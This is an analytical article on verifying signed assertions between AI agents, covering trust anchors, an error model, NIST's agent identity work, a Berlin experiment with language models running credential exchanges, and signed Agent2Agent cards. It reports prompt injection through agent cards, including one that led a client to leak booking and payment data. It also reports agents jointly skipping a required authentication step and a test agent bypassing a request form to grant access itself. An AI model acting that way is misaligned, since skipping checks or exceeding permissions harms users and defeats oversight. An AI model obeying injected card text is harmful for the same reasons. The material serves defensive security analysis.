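# Signed assertions between AI agents: whether automated verification reduces error

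## Signed assertions and what checking them establishes

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a person or organisation and chooses its own next steps. Agents search, order, pay and hand work to other agents. To do this, they must act on statements from parties they have never dealt with, such as that a shop may sell a certain brand or that another company's agent may spend up to a limit. An agent can accept such a statement unchecked, or it can ask for a signed assertion, which is a statement with a digital signature. The signature shows which key signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. An ordinary program can check the signature and the terms before the agent acts.

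Suppose an office's agent has to buy forty toner cartridges, and the office requires that toner come from a seller authorised by the printer's maker. The agent finds a shop whose page includes the words "authorised reseller", which anyone who can put up a web page could write. It finds nothing odd about the rest of the site and buys. The agent has relied on presented content, meaning text that it believes or doubts based on how it appears.

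In the second version of the purchase, the shop sends a short file instead. The file names the printer's maker as issuer (the party that makes and signs an assertion), the shop as subject, a product line, a country, a start date and an end date, and it carries a signature made with the maker's key. A verifier, here ordinary code with no language model in it, checks the file, and the agent buys only if the check passes. The agent is the relying agent, the one that acts on somebody else's assertion. The claim is the same as in the first version, but only someone with the maker's key could have produced the signed file.

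### Keys, signatures and fixed bytes

A signature scheme consists of three procedures. The first generates a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The second uses the private key to produce a signature on a message. The third takes the public key, the message and the signature and returns yes or no. Cryptographers consider a scheme secure if an attacker who has the public key, and has already obtained signatures on any messages they chose, still cannot feasibly compute a valid signature on a new message.

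In a toy version of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, the public key might be the pair (55, 3) and the private exponent 27. A hash function computes a short number, the digest, from the bytes of the shop's file; suppose it is 8. The maker raises 8 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 2, as the signature. The verifier cubes the signature, gets 8, and checks that this matches the digest of the file it received. If somebody had changed the country in the file, the digest would have been different and the check would have failed. Anybody can factor 55 into 5 and 11 and work out the private exponent, so real RSA keys run to more than six hundred digits. Real schemes also pad the digest before signing.

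The digest depends on every byte, so two files with the same meaning can have different digests. If one file lists the seller before the country and another lists the country first, a signature over one fails on the other. Software often reorders fields, drops spaces or rewrites 500.0 as 500 when it stores a file and passes it on. Canonicalization prevents these changes from breaking the signature by putting the file into one agreed byte form. The issuer sorts the fields, strips the spaces and writes numbers in a set way before signing, and the verifier repeats these steps before checking. Some formats avoid this work by sending the exact bytes that the issuer signed. Genuine files fail the check if the two sides canonicalize slightly differently, and if the rule discards something that matters, an attacker can alter that part and the signature still passes.

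So far the check has established only that the holder of some private key signed the file. It has not established that the key belongs to the printer's maker, and a fraudster can make a new key pair in well under a second. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, makes the general point that a signature from a key an agent generated for itself gives the other side no basis for accepting anything. The document is an individual Internet-Draft from a security company, a work in progress that no standards body has adopted. The relying party also needs a trust anchor, a public key that it already holds and accepts without further proof because the key came by a route it trusts. A chain of signatures can then link other keys to the anchor. For example, a trade registry's key may sign the statement that a certain key belongs to the maker, and the maker's key then signs the shop's authorisation.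 Web browsers come with a list of trust anchors built in. In the toner case, somebody in the office has to choose the anchor, because checking signatures cannot determine which anchor to trust.

Proposals for agents repeatedly use two standard building blocks, verifiable credentials and decentralized identifiers (DIDs). A verifiable credential is a signed set of claims about a subject, in a standard format that any verifier can check. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a triangle in which an issuer signs claims about a holder, the holder keeps the credential in a wallet or in the agent's own software, and a verifier requests and validates it before granting anything. A DID is a name that leads to a small document containing the subject's public keys and contact points. The subject can prove the name is its own by signing with the matching private key.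 The paper describes DIDs as made from a public key, which is true of some kinds, but others are based on something else, such as a web domain. Verifiers can look up identifiers, credential formats and notices of withdrawal in a registry, often a blockchain.

DIDs appeal for agents, which operators copy and retire by the thousand, because nobody has to run a central register. But a DID is only a name linked to a key, and Ramil and colleagues assume in their threat model that attackers can register valid DIDs at negligible cost. The shop can use its DID to prove that it is the subject of the file, but this gives the office no reason to believe what the file says. That still depends on whether the office recognises the issuer.

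### The check in order

The verifier checks the signature first. It converts the file to canonical form, computes the digest and tests the signature against the public key that the file points to. If the test fails, the verifier stops, because someone other than the claimed signer might have written any field in the file.

The verifier then traces the issuer's key back to a trust anchor and checks whether the issuer has the authority to make this kind of claim. A chamber of commerce may have a valid key and a valid chain to a trust anchor but no authority over who may sell a manufacturer's toner.

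Then the verifier has to link the file to the subject and to the action. Files are easy to copy, so a dishonest shop could send an honest shop's authorisation. To rule this out, the verifier asks the shop to sign a random number with the private key that belongs to the subject named in the file. Many credentials in daily use have no such link. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that static keys and bearer tokens (strings of characters that open an account to whoever presents them) do not prove identity at all, because anyone who obtains one can use it. The post recommends protocols that also make the sender prove possession of a key.

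Tying the assertion to the action matters as much. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in a trade publication, describes an employee who asks an assistant to get her view access to a dashboard. Her sign-in establishes who she is and her request shows what she wants, but neither settles what the agent may do for her. In the proposed design, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for view access. The request system checks the submission against that record and accepts a match only once. A different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation. For the toner, the equivalent is comparing the product line and country in the file with the order the agent is about to place.

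Checking freshness means confirming that the file is within its start and end dates and that an order is not a replay of an earlier one. An order that was valid at ten o'clock should not go through again at eleven because somebody recorded it and resent it. Sharif's draft therefore has agents sign every operation and include a timestamp and a single-use number in each, whereas most systems authenticate once per session.

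An issuer may withdraw a file before it expires, so the verifier checks the file's revocation status with a registry or the issuer. This check is hard to combine with offline verification, which designers also like. Anyone with the issuing authority's public key can verify the "agent passport" in Sharif's draft offline, but an offline verifier cannot learn that the authority has recently withdrawn the passport.

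Finally, the relying party applies its own policy to a file that has passed every other check. For example, it might refer orders above a certain sum to a person, or no longer deal with this shop because of a late delivery. Sharif defines trust itself as a policy decision by one party to accept the claims or actions of another, and places the whole sequence of checks in a "Trust Gate", which allows or denies an operation before it runs. The gate also needs a rule for when a step cannot finish, such as when the registry does not respond. It can abstain, refusing to act, or proceed without the answer.

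All these steps are deterministic: ordinary code performs them and gives the same answer for the same input, which includes the clock and the revocation status. Much of the sequence would work without cryptography. A program can compare dates, countries and order limits in an unsigned file and catch an honest seller's mistake, but it can't detect that a seller has changed the dates to pass. So when a system with signed, structured files makes fewer errors than one without them, the structure and the checking code may account for some of the reduction, and the signature only for the rest.

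### What a pass leaves open

Suppose the shop's file passes every step. The office now knows that the maker's key signed these words about this shop and that the maker has not published a withdrawal. The words may still be false, because a clerk at the maker may have picked the wrong shop from a list or taken a bribe. In Sharif's terms, the file is an attestation, a claim that is only as reliable as the party making it. Sharif contrasts this with evidence, which anyone can verify without trusting its producer, such as the hash of a file or a signed hash of the exact request and response in a database query, linked to the previous record in a log. The distinction is useful, but the second example establishes only which bytes somebody recorded. If the database returned a wrong answer, the log preserves it. A party that keeps its own log can also write a false entry at the start, which is why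 Sharif wants an outside anchor for the log.

A pass also does not show that the claim is still true. The maker may have ended the contract on Monday but not thought to revoke the file, which is valid until December. Revocation status shows only whether the issuer has revoked the file, and the issuer may not have noticed that anything changed.

Verifying a signed assertion also doesn't establish that its subject is fit for the purpose. An authorised seller can be out of stock, overpriced or bad at packing. The gap between authorisation and fitness is wider for agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, observe that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. They make a similar point about certificates for running software, which authenticate the container but not its content.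 Ramil and colleagues describe an operator who registers a valid identifier, builds a good reputation and then replaces the underlying model with a malicious one. Every signature still verifies because the key has not changed.

Finally, the office may not have wanted this purchase. The person who asked for toner may have meant the recycled kind. A signed approval from that person reduces this risk, but the signature doesn't show how much they understood when they approved. NIST's post compares agents that ask for permission too often to a known attack on login systems, in which criminals send approval requests until the victim accepts one without looking. Users who get too many requests learn to click "allow" by reflex, and their approvals are still formally valid.

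A signature has some value even on a false claim, because the signer cannot easily deny having made it and an office that lost money knows whom to pursue. But this helps only after the office has made the mistaken purchase.

### An account of the errors

A simple count keeps these effects apart. Let an agent receive N messages. A share q of them is forged or altered, and a share f is genuine but false. An agent that acts on all of them makes

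N(q + f)

errors. Now put a verifier in front of the agent. It misses a share m of the forgeries and has no view on the truth of the rest, so the errors that remain are

N(qm + f).

The verifier also refuses a share r of the genuine messages by mistake, which comes to N(1 − q)r wrong refusals. (Strictly, a few of those refused messages were false, so the refusal did some accidental good. For small r the difference is slight, and the formula ignores it.)

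In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 messages are forgeries, 50 are genuine but false, and the verifier catches nearly all the forgeries (m is close to 0). Errors fall from 70 to about 50, so five in seven remain even though the verifier works almost perfectly. With 60 forgeries and 10 false statements, the same verifier would reduce errors from 70 to about 10. The proportion of errors that a check removes is q(1 − m)/(q + f), which depends at least as much on the mix of errors as on the quality of the check. Signing will therefore look almost completely effective in an experiment where every bad message is a forgery, and nearly useless in one where the errors are honest issuers' mistakes. Neither result would be a good guide to a market with a different mix.

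Refusing genuine messages also does harm. If acting on a bad message does harm a and refusing a good one does harm b, the check reduces total harm when q(1 − m)a exceeds (1 − q)rb. In the invented case with r at 1 per cent, the verifier prevents 20 errors and refuses about 10 genuine messages. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the check stops being worthwhile once r passes roughly 2 per cent. Where a wrong refusal wastes a few minutes and a wrong purchase costs thousands, a much less accurate check would still be worthwhile.

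In practice r can be very large because most senders do not sign. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP, an open protocol that connects language models to outside tools) in April 2026, and reports that 99.4 per cent of them had no cryptographic identity verification, no message signing and no protection against replay. The count is Sharif's own, and Sharif's company works in this field. It may also overstate the lack of identity verification, since a server reached over an ordinary encrypted web connection does prove its domain name. But if the figure is roughly right, an agent that insisted on signed messages would have had almost no tools to use.

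The account makes two more simplifications. First, its baseline is an agent that acts on everything, which is unrealistic because agents sometimes refuse to act on a suspicious page. If the agent would have fallen for only half of the forgeries anyway, the verifier in the example prevents 10 errors instead of 20. Second, the account holds f fixed. An issuer that has to sign a claim may take more care over it, which would lower f. An agent that has seen a check pass may stop looking for other signs that a statement is false, and so act on false statements it used to catch.

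### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and nothing in the model enforces a firm boundary between them. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in a web page, a document or a tool's description so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In the toner purchase, a line hidden in the shop's page might make the agent act as though the office's rule on authorised sellers had already been met.

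A deterministic verifier has one advantage against injected text: it reads fields and computes digests, and does not follow instructions written in the file. This advantage lasts only as long as a failed check blocks the purchase. If the verifier just reports its result to the language model, and the model then decides, the injected text can still influence the decision.

Signing also does not remove injected instructions from a text. A product's maker may sign a description that includes a customer's review containing such an instruction. The model would still receive the instruction, even though the signature is valid.

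The worse case is an agent that holds valid credentials but takes orders from the wrong person. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted component that someone steers into using its privileges for another party's ends. Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of a cloud company, interviewed in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), recommends short-lived credentials and a proxy that attaches them so that the agent never sees them. He adds that neither measure stops a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. An agent can also overstep without an attacker. The opinion piece about the dashboard opens with a test agent that was told the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. It skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself.

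To the shop, such a message looks correct. The order has a valid signature from the office's agent, is within the agent's limits and has not expired. Only the implied statement that the office wants the order is false. These messages count towards f in the error account, and a better signature check would not catch them. Tighter limits on what the agent may order help because they make the worst possible order smaller.

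### Why standards bodies took up agent identity

Login systems that predate agents assume that the user is a person at a browser or a known piece of software. Most applications use a protocol called OAuth to get limited access to someone's account. Sharif objects that OAuth identifies the application but not the agent inside it that makes the decisions. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys. When an agent uses a person's login, nobody can tell afterwards which of them placed an order.

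The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published a white paper on the subject on 7 October 2025. Its later reply to a NIST inquiry (OpenID Foundation, 2026) attributes the problem to people and agents expecting fine-grained answers from an identity layer whose deployment is still maturing. NIST gave a more commercial motive when it announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, warning that innovators could face a fragmented market and slow adoption without interoperability and confidence in agents' reliability. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (ANSI, 2026), a notice of 18 February from the American standards institute, lists the initiative's three lines of work as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity.

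NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, is handling the detailed work. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) suggested a project on the subject in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper published in February. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how to identify and authorise agents, how to audit them so that nobody can later deny an action, and how to prevent or limit prompt injection. It received more than 600 responses. In September NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

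*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they give every agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a log that the agent cannot alter. To stop a confused deputy, NIST asks for delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions together, because it does not expect any one principle to be enough. It holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

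These are still principles. Otsuka and colleagues noted in April that the concept paper gave no guidance on implementation, and in November *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk listing, still described the demonstration project as planned. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and lists a draft project description as forthcoming. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use in place of AI.) NCCoE accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The last planned product is a practice guide with working examples and build details. Biometric Update reports that NIST concedes today's standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten tenets.

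## Language models that run a credential exchange themselves

Each check in the toner purchase works only if it is run at the right moment on the right file, which ordinary code handled in that example. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) gave this job to language models instead and reported the results in November 2025. Ordinary programs still did all the cryptography, but the models often failed to complete the procedure, and in one run two agents agreed to skip part of the procedure.

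### Two domains and a shared ledger

The team built two security domains to represent two organisations that each run their own agents. They used the toolkit LangChain to make the agents in one domain and another toolkit, AutoGen, for those in the other. Every agent had a decentralized identifier, with its public keys on a test ledger that the Province of British Columbia operates. Neither domain ran any part of the ledger, so neither had to rely on the other's servers to learn a key. Each domain ran its own resolver, a service that takes an identifier and returns the document with its keys.

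An ordinary agent started with a basic credential, which it could use to introduce itself inside its own domain. To deal with the other domain, it needed a rich credential, and one agent in each domain did nothing but issue these. Similarly, a new employee might show a letter of appointment to get a staff badge, then show the badge at a client's front desk.

To get its rich credential, an agent contacts the issuing agent, and each asks the other to prove who it is. Each puts its credential into a presentation, a wrapper it signs with its private key to show that the credential is its own. The recipient looks up the sender's and the credential issuer's public keys on the ledger and checks both signatures. Once both agents have passed, the issuing agent signs the rich credential and sends it. The team called this second part attestation. Later, the agent contacts an agent in the other domain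 over Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for messages between agents, and the two exchange presentations again, this time with their rich credentials inside.

All of this assumes that each domain already accepts the other's issuer. The team left open how organisations would decide which issuers to accept and how they would share the list. They suggested borrowing from the legal framework for lists of trusted issuers in eIDAS, the European Union's regulation on electronic identification.

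### The model as courier

Tools (ordinary programs that an agent can call) did the cryptography. The language model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any message) described the sequence of steps in plain language from that agent's point of view. The model read each incoming message, worked out which step came next, passed the credential to a tool, read the result and wrote a reply.

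The team made this choice partly because a credential can contain claims in free text, which a model can interpret but a fixed program cannot. A system prompt is also easy to change, so an operator could relax the procedure where the situation allowed it. The team's example was authenticating in only one direction.

But the credentials had to pass through the model as text, several times per exchange. A model forwards a file by writing it out again one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and any token can come out wrong, whereas an ordinary program copies the file's bytes. To use invented numbers, if a credential is 1,000 tokens long and the model rewrites it four times, getting one token in 10,000 wrong, the chance that the credential is undamaged at the end is 0.9999 to the power 4,000, or about 67 per cent. A single wrong token is enough to break the credential's signature, even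 though a reader would hardly notice that error rate in a summary of a meeting.

### Completion rates

The experiment covered three processes. The first two were mutual authentication followed by the issue of a rich credential, one inside the LangChain domain and the other inside the AutoGen domain. The third was mutual authentication across the two domains, with the rich credentials already issued. The team ran each single-domain process 100 times per model and the cross-domain process 10 times per model. The paper mentions five OpenAI models but names only four (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), so the total was either 840 or 1,050 runs. The team set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each token, to zero.

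Completion rates varied widely. Agents running on GPT-4.1 completed the AutoGen and cross-domain processes in nearly every run but had a low completion rate on the LangChain process. The team judged that every model they tested had room for improvement.

The gap between LangChain and AutoGen is odd, since the procedure was the same and the system prompts were largely identical. The team attributed part of it to differences in how the two domains gave agents their tools. The surrounding software also affects GPT-4.1's results in other tests. On CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research results, a Princeton leaderboard's page on the model, *GPT-4.1 (April 2025)*, lists scores of 33.33 per cent with one agent program and 22.22 per cent with another. A completion rate from the Berlin experiment therefore reflects the toolkit and prompt as well as the model.

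The good cross-domain result needs more caution than the others because it comes from only ten runs. Even if the true failure rate were 26 per cent, all ten runs would succeed about 5 per cent of the time. The agents also had less to do, because nobody had to issue a credential.

### How the runs failed

In several runs the model corrupted a credential while passing it on, by leaving out required fields or misspelling attribute names. Verification then failed, as it should, but the receiving agent could not tell this accident from tampering, because a signature check fails the same way in both cases.

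Some agents lost track of data they had already obtained and incorrectly asked for it again. Others completed mutual authentication and then waited indefinitely for more data when they should have begun the attestation. AI Digest, which runs a public experiment where several models share a group chat, describes GPT-4.1 getting stuck in a similar way. While waiting for files that another model had marked as locked, it posted almost the same message more than 40 times in 30 minutes, noting that it was pausing "per protocol". This is one anecdote from a different setting, but it suggests that the waiting was not specific to the Berlin prompts.

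The two agents in a run could also end up at different steps of the exchange. Each tracked its progress using only its own transcript, so one might still be waiting for a proof of identity while the other had moved on to requesting the credential, and their messages then arrived out of order. Conventional protocol software avoids much of this by storing the current step in a variable and rejecting any message that does not belong to it.

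One cause of failure was unrelated to the models. The credentials used JSON-LD, a format in which a field named @context points to web documents that define the other fields. The verifying program needs those definitions to put the credential into its agreed byte form, so when it could not fetch them, verification failed even though the credential was undamaged. Code that ran the whole exchange would have the same problem unless it kept local copies of the definitions.

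Agents sometimes tried to repair a failed exchange. For instance, when a reply contained a misspelt attribute, some agents encouraged the other side to try again without being prompted to. These attempts increased the number of model calls.

### The run that skipped a check

Across all the tests, the team saw one failure that they considered critical for security. During an attestation, the agent asking for a credential and the agent checking it departed from their roles and agreed that one-way authentication was enough, although the system prompt required authentication in both directions. The issuing agent then issued the credential.

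The team had given this same relaxation as an example of useful flexibility. They wanted an agent to be able to drop one direction when circumstances justified it, but in this run the agents dropped it without permission. Natural-language instructions allow both, and it's hard to see how a prompt could allow the first and reliably prevent the second.

Such a run can cause harm after the conversation ends. If the unchecked party was the one requesting the credential, the issuer has validly signed a credential for an agent it never identified. When the other domain later checks that credential, it will find the signature correct and accept it. In the error account, this mistake counts towards f, the genuine but false statements.

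An agent skipped the step in one of the 800 attestation runs of the four named models. That is a rate of about 0.1 per cent, and the data are compatible with anything up to about 0.7 per cent. Even the upper figure may be too low, because many runs broke down early and may never have reached that step. The agents were also all cooperating. The team measured completion, time, model calls and tokens, and none of the three processes included an impostor who tried to talk an agent out of a check. An attacker would look for wording that makes skipping likely, so the rate among cooperating agents is a poor guide to the rate under attack.

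### Sound checks and unreliable procedures

A check is sound if it never accepts something it should refuse. The Berlin experiment gives no reason to doubt that the signature checks were sound. They refused the damaged credentials, and in the run with one-way authentication, one check was never run, but no check returned a wrong answer. A procedure can fail to carry out a check reliably even when the check is sound.

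The error account can take this in with one more quantity. Let c be the share of cases in which the check really runs before the agent acts. If the check misses a share m of forgeries when it runs, the procedure as a whole misses

1 − c(1 − m).

With a nearly perfect check, m is close to 0 and the expression is close to 1 − c. If an agent skips the check in one case in 50, about 2 per cent of forgeries get through, however strong the cryptography.

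Most of the Berlin failures were wrong refusals, in which a genuine agent with a genuine credential did not get through because a model had mangled the file or stopped too soon. For a single purchase, that may be only a nuisance. But an operator whose agents fail to authenticate half the time will be tempted to let them proceed without authentication, which would lower c in a way that none of the experiments capture.

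Completion rates can also mislead about safety. The team counted a LangChain or AutoGen run as complete only if both mutual authentication and the attestation had succeeded. Under a looser measure, such as whether the agent ended up with its credential, the run with one-way authentication would have counted as a success. Anyone testing such a system has to check which steps ran as well as the outcome.

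### Time and tokens

Looking up keys on the ledger and running the procedure's code together took less than 1 per cent of the time. Most of the rest went to the models, which the agents called one after another, although the procedure has only a few steps. In the cross-domain process, there were also delays in closing the A2A conversation after authentication had succeeded, which the team could not explain. The team warned that the timings depend on how quickly OpenAI's service responded during the tests.

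Credentials cost more for a model to handle than ordinary prose because they are written in JSON, whose brackets and quotation marks take extra tokens. At the prices on the Princeton page, $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written, GPT-4.1 costs one cent to read a 1,000-token credential and write it out once. A program can forward the same file for almost nothing and without introducing errors.

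### Moving the routing into code

The team next plans to move the routing of credentials and presentations from the model to a deterministic part of the agent. The model would still start conversations, decide under privacy rules whether to share a credential, and interpret the claims in credentials that other agents present.

In such a design, the model might call a single function with the name of the other agent. Code would then request the presentation, look up the keys, test the signatures and return a result. The credential would stay in storage, so the model could not introduce typos by rewriting it. A timer would prevent indefinite waiting, and the function that issues credentials could require a record that both agents had authenticated each other before it signed. Wallet apps on phones already run exchanges of this kind in code. The model could still interpret free-text claims,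 which was one of the team's reasons for using a model.

Running the exchange in code still leaves two problems. A signed free-text claim can carry a prompt injection. And if the model decides when to start the exchange, it can skip it and go straight to the purchase, so the code never runs. To prevent this, the program that carries out the action must require the result of the check before it proceeds.

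The Berlin team concluded that their approach was technically feasible, that its limits appear once a model alone controls a security procedure, and that the practical use of that particular arrangement is "at least questionable". Their evidence comes from one prototype and one company's models. *SS-ZKR* (2026), a paper on routing encrypted messages between agents, makes a broader claim than the team did, citing the experiment as showing that delegating security orchestration to language models is unreliable.

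Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and there appears to be no published repeat with 2026 models. *AgentDID* (2026) uses the same building blocks, giving each agent a key pair for requesting credentials and signing presentations, but it tests a new design rather than rerunning the Berlin processes. Newer models may well copy a credential without error and keep better track of the current step, so the completion rates describe only the generation tested. The case for putting the routing in code depends less on those rates. A better model would raise c, but a program that refuses to issue a credential until both checks have passed fixes c at 1 for that step, provided the program itself has no faults.

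## Signed agent cards in the Agent2Agent protocol

The two domains in the Berlin experiment exchanged credentials over Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation that June. A2A also lets publishers sign an agent card, which other agents read before sending any work. The card is often their only basis for deciding whether to delegate. Anyone who knows which key to expect can use the signature to detect a changed card, but not false or hostile content written by the card's real owner.

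### How an agent finds a delegate

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines an agent card as a JSON file that describes an agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The agent that assigns work is the client, and the agent that takes it on is the remote agent. The client can fetch the card from a fixed path on the remote agent's web domain or get it from a catalogue. Ghumare (2026) notes in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that there is no standard registry, so each operator has to find or build a catalogue. The client depends heavily on the card because A2A is designed to hide a remote agent's tools, memory and reasoning.

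Each skill on a card has an identifier, a name, a prose description and some tags. A2A does not define what any of these mean, so either a language model or a routing table written by the operator has to match tasks to skills. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a blog post from a security company, describes a client that uses a model. The client combines the operator's instructions, the names and descriptions of all known agents, and the user's request into one prompt, and the model chooses which agent gets the task. *Agent Card Poisoning*, from Keysight, a company that sells network tests, describes a client that collected the cards before any user made a request, then copied every card word for word into the model's prompt. Text written by a stranger can therefore influence the model even when the stranger's agent is a poor match for the task.

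### Signing and checking a card

Suppose the toner shop runs an ordering agent and publishes this card, shortened here to a few fields:

```json
{
  "name": "Harbour Toner ordering agent",
  "version": "1.2",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{"url": "https://agent.harbourtoner.example/a2a"}],
  "skills": [{"id": "order-toner",
              "description": "Quotes prices and takes orders for toner."}]
}
```

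To sign the card, the shop's software first puts it into canonical form using the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. The scheme sorts the fields, so "skills" comes before "supportedInterfaces" and, inside the skill, "description" comes before "id". The software then creates a JSON Web Signature, a standard format with a short header that names the algorithm and the key. The header can also include jku, a web address where clients can download the public key. The software signs the header and the canonical card together with the private key, then adds the result to the card in a separate field.

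The office's verifier removes that field, canonicalizes the rest, obtains the public key named in the header and checks the signature. Ghumare notes that the A2A software kits for Python and JavaScript already include functions for signing and verifying cards. But AG2's *Card Signing*, the manual of one agent toolkit, describes signing and verifying as separate options that an operator has to switch on, so a client that never verifies cards gains nothing from a shop's signature.

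If the office's verifier already holds the shop's public key, it gives these results:

| Change | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| A catalogue reorders the fields or adds spaces | Passes, because the canonical form is the same |
| Someone replaces the web address with their own | Fails |
| Someone adds a sentence to the skill's description | Fails |
| Someone copies the card, changes the address and signs it with a new key | Fails |
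| Someone removes the signature | There is nothing to check, so the client's rule for unsigned cards decides |
| Someone serves an old card that the shop has since replaced | Passes for as long as the verifier accepts the old key |
| The shop signs a false or hostile description | Passes |
| The shop changes the program behind the address | Passes |

### What the specification requires

A2A has supported signed agent cards since version 0.3 but does not enforce signing, according to Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025). Version 1.0, from 2026, specified the exact procedure, but publishers may still choose whether to sign, and clients should verify a signature when there is one, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide. An attacker who cannot forge the shop's signature can therefore delete it and hope that the client accepts unsigned cards,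 which the standard allows. To close this gap, the office has to refuse unsigned cards, at least from agents that it knows to sign.

Messages and results have no comparable protection. The specification defines a message as a role plus one or more parts, and an artifact (the output of a task) as a set of parts. Neither definition includes a signature. An encrypted web connection stops outsiders from altering a message between two agents, but it doesn't protect the message once an agent has received it. If the shop's agent passes on a price list from a wholesaler's agent, it can change the prices, and the office has no signature from the wholesaler to check them against. Operators can add signatures with outside software such as JACS, which signs artifacts, as described in JACS's *A2A Interoperability*.

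In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined version 1.0.0 of the protocol, assuming that everyone follows every rule and turns on every optional safeguard, including card signing. They used language models to turn the specification into 929 formal statements and then into a state machine, which maps the situations an exchange can be in (37 states) and the steps between them (76 transitions). They searched it for ways an attacker who follows the rules can defeat one of the specification's security goals, and found eleven. One is a gap in the integrity of artifacts that arrive in chunks.

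The models' findings needed human correction. Three of the authors reviewed the 16 candidate flaws that survived the automated check and discarded one as a duplicate and four because existing rules already prevented the attack. The remaining eleven depend largely on the authors' reading, although the authors built machine-checked models of three, including the one about false skills. In each model, the attack worked despite A2A's existing protections but failed once the proposed fix was added. The study covers the text of the standard, so it does not show how often anyone could exploit these flaws in a running system.

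There appears to be no count of how many public agent cards are signed. Lumar, a company that audits websites, notes in its guide *A2A agent card* that nobody has independently measured even the adoption of the cards themselves. The closest figure comes from a different protocol, MCP, where Sharif found that almost no servers sign their messages.

### Copied cards and the key to expect

Language models are poor at spotting a copied agent card from its text. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) asked a client agent to pick the one genuine card out of eleven, the other ten being copies that a language model had subtly altered. Averaged over several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1, the agent failed about 82 per cent of the time in each of the three fields tested: travel, healthcare and finance. Picking at random would fail 91 per cent of the time, so the models did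 only a little better than chance. The test was hard, with ten near-copies to one original, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

A client with the genuine agent's public key could do the same task without judging any prose, because only one of the eleven cards would pass verification. This is the strongest case for signed cards. In the error account, the copies count toward q, the forged or altered messages, and a verifier with the right key removes nearly all of them.

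The result of checking a card's signature depends on where the client gets the key. If the client downloads it from the address in the card's own header, a forger can host their own key, point the header to it and pass the check. The check then shows only that whoever wrote the card also controls the key. Lotfi and colleagues list this as a flaw in A2A's key trust model. Their proposal for certifying skills would require clients to take keys from trust anchors set up in advance and ignore any address in the card.

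A client could instead require the key's address to belong to the same web domain as the agent. This stops a forger who doesn't control the shop's domain from changing the card on its way through a catalogue. But if the client fetched the card directly from the shop's domain over an encrypted connection, the domain has already been authenticated and the signature adds little. In either case, the office still has to know which domain is the shop's. Ghumare makes a similar separation, with the client first verifying the signature and then deciding whether it wants to give work to the organisation behind the key.

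### Hostile text under a valid signature

LevelBlue's tester set up four dummy agents. Three of them repeated text, reported the weather and converted currencies. The fourth was a rogue whose description claimed general excellence and asked that it be preferred. The demonstration involved no copying. When the tester asked what one pound was worth in dollars, the model identified the currency agent as the direct match in its written reasoning, but chose the rogue because of its claimed superiority and priority. LevelBlue reports a single question and doesn't name the model, so the result shows only that the trick can work.

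The rogue agent's card was unsigned, but a signature would have made no difference because the agent was presenting its own card, which its owner could have signed honestly. In LevelBlue's hypothetical attack, the attacker takes over a legitimate agent and rewrites its card. A signature would help there if the owner kept the signing key on another machine, because the attacker could not sign the rewritten card.

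In a test Keysight published in March 2026, a user asked a client agent to book a hotel and supplied a name, a destination, dates and payment card details. The agent card of a remote booking agent contained instructions addressed to the client's model, a form of prompt injection. The model planned to send the full booking data to an outside address before delegating the booking as usual, and the client's software carried out both steps with tools it was allowed to use. Because the booking went ahead, the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

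Keysight tested this one scenario, and its write-up names no model and gives no success rate. The write-up also announces that customers can now run the attack in Keysight's test product with a model of their choice. The mechanism is plausible because it is ordinary prompt injection through a new route, but the test can't be used to estimate how often a current model would comply.

An agent can also be malicious even when its card looks harmless. Li and colleagues placed one agent with hidden functions in an otherwise honest system and ran ordinary tasks. They report a success rate of 100 per cent for this attack, meaning the system never noticed the mismatch between the agent and its card. Scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. Examining the card could not have prevented this, because nothing on it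 was altered or openly hostile.

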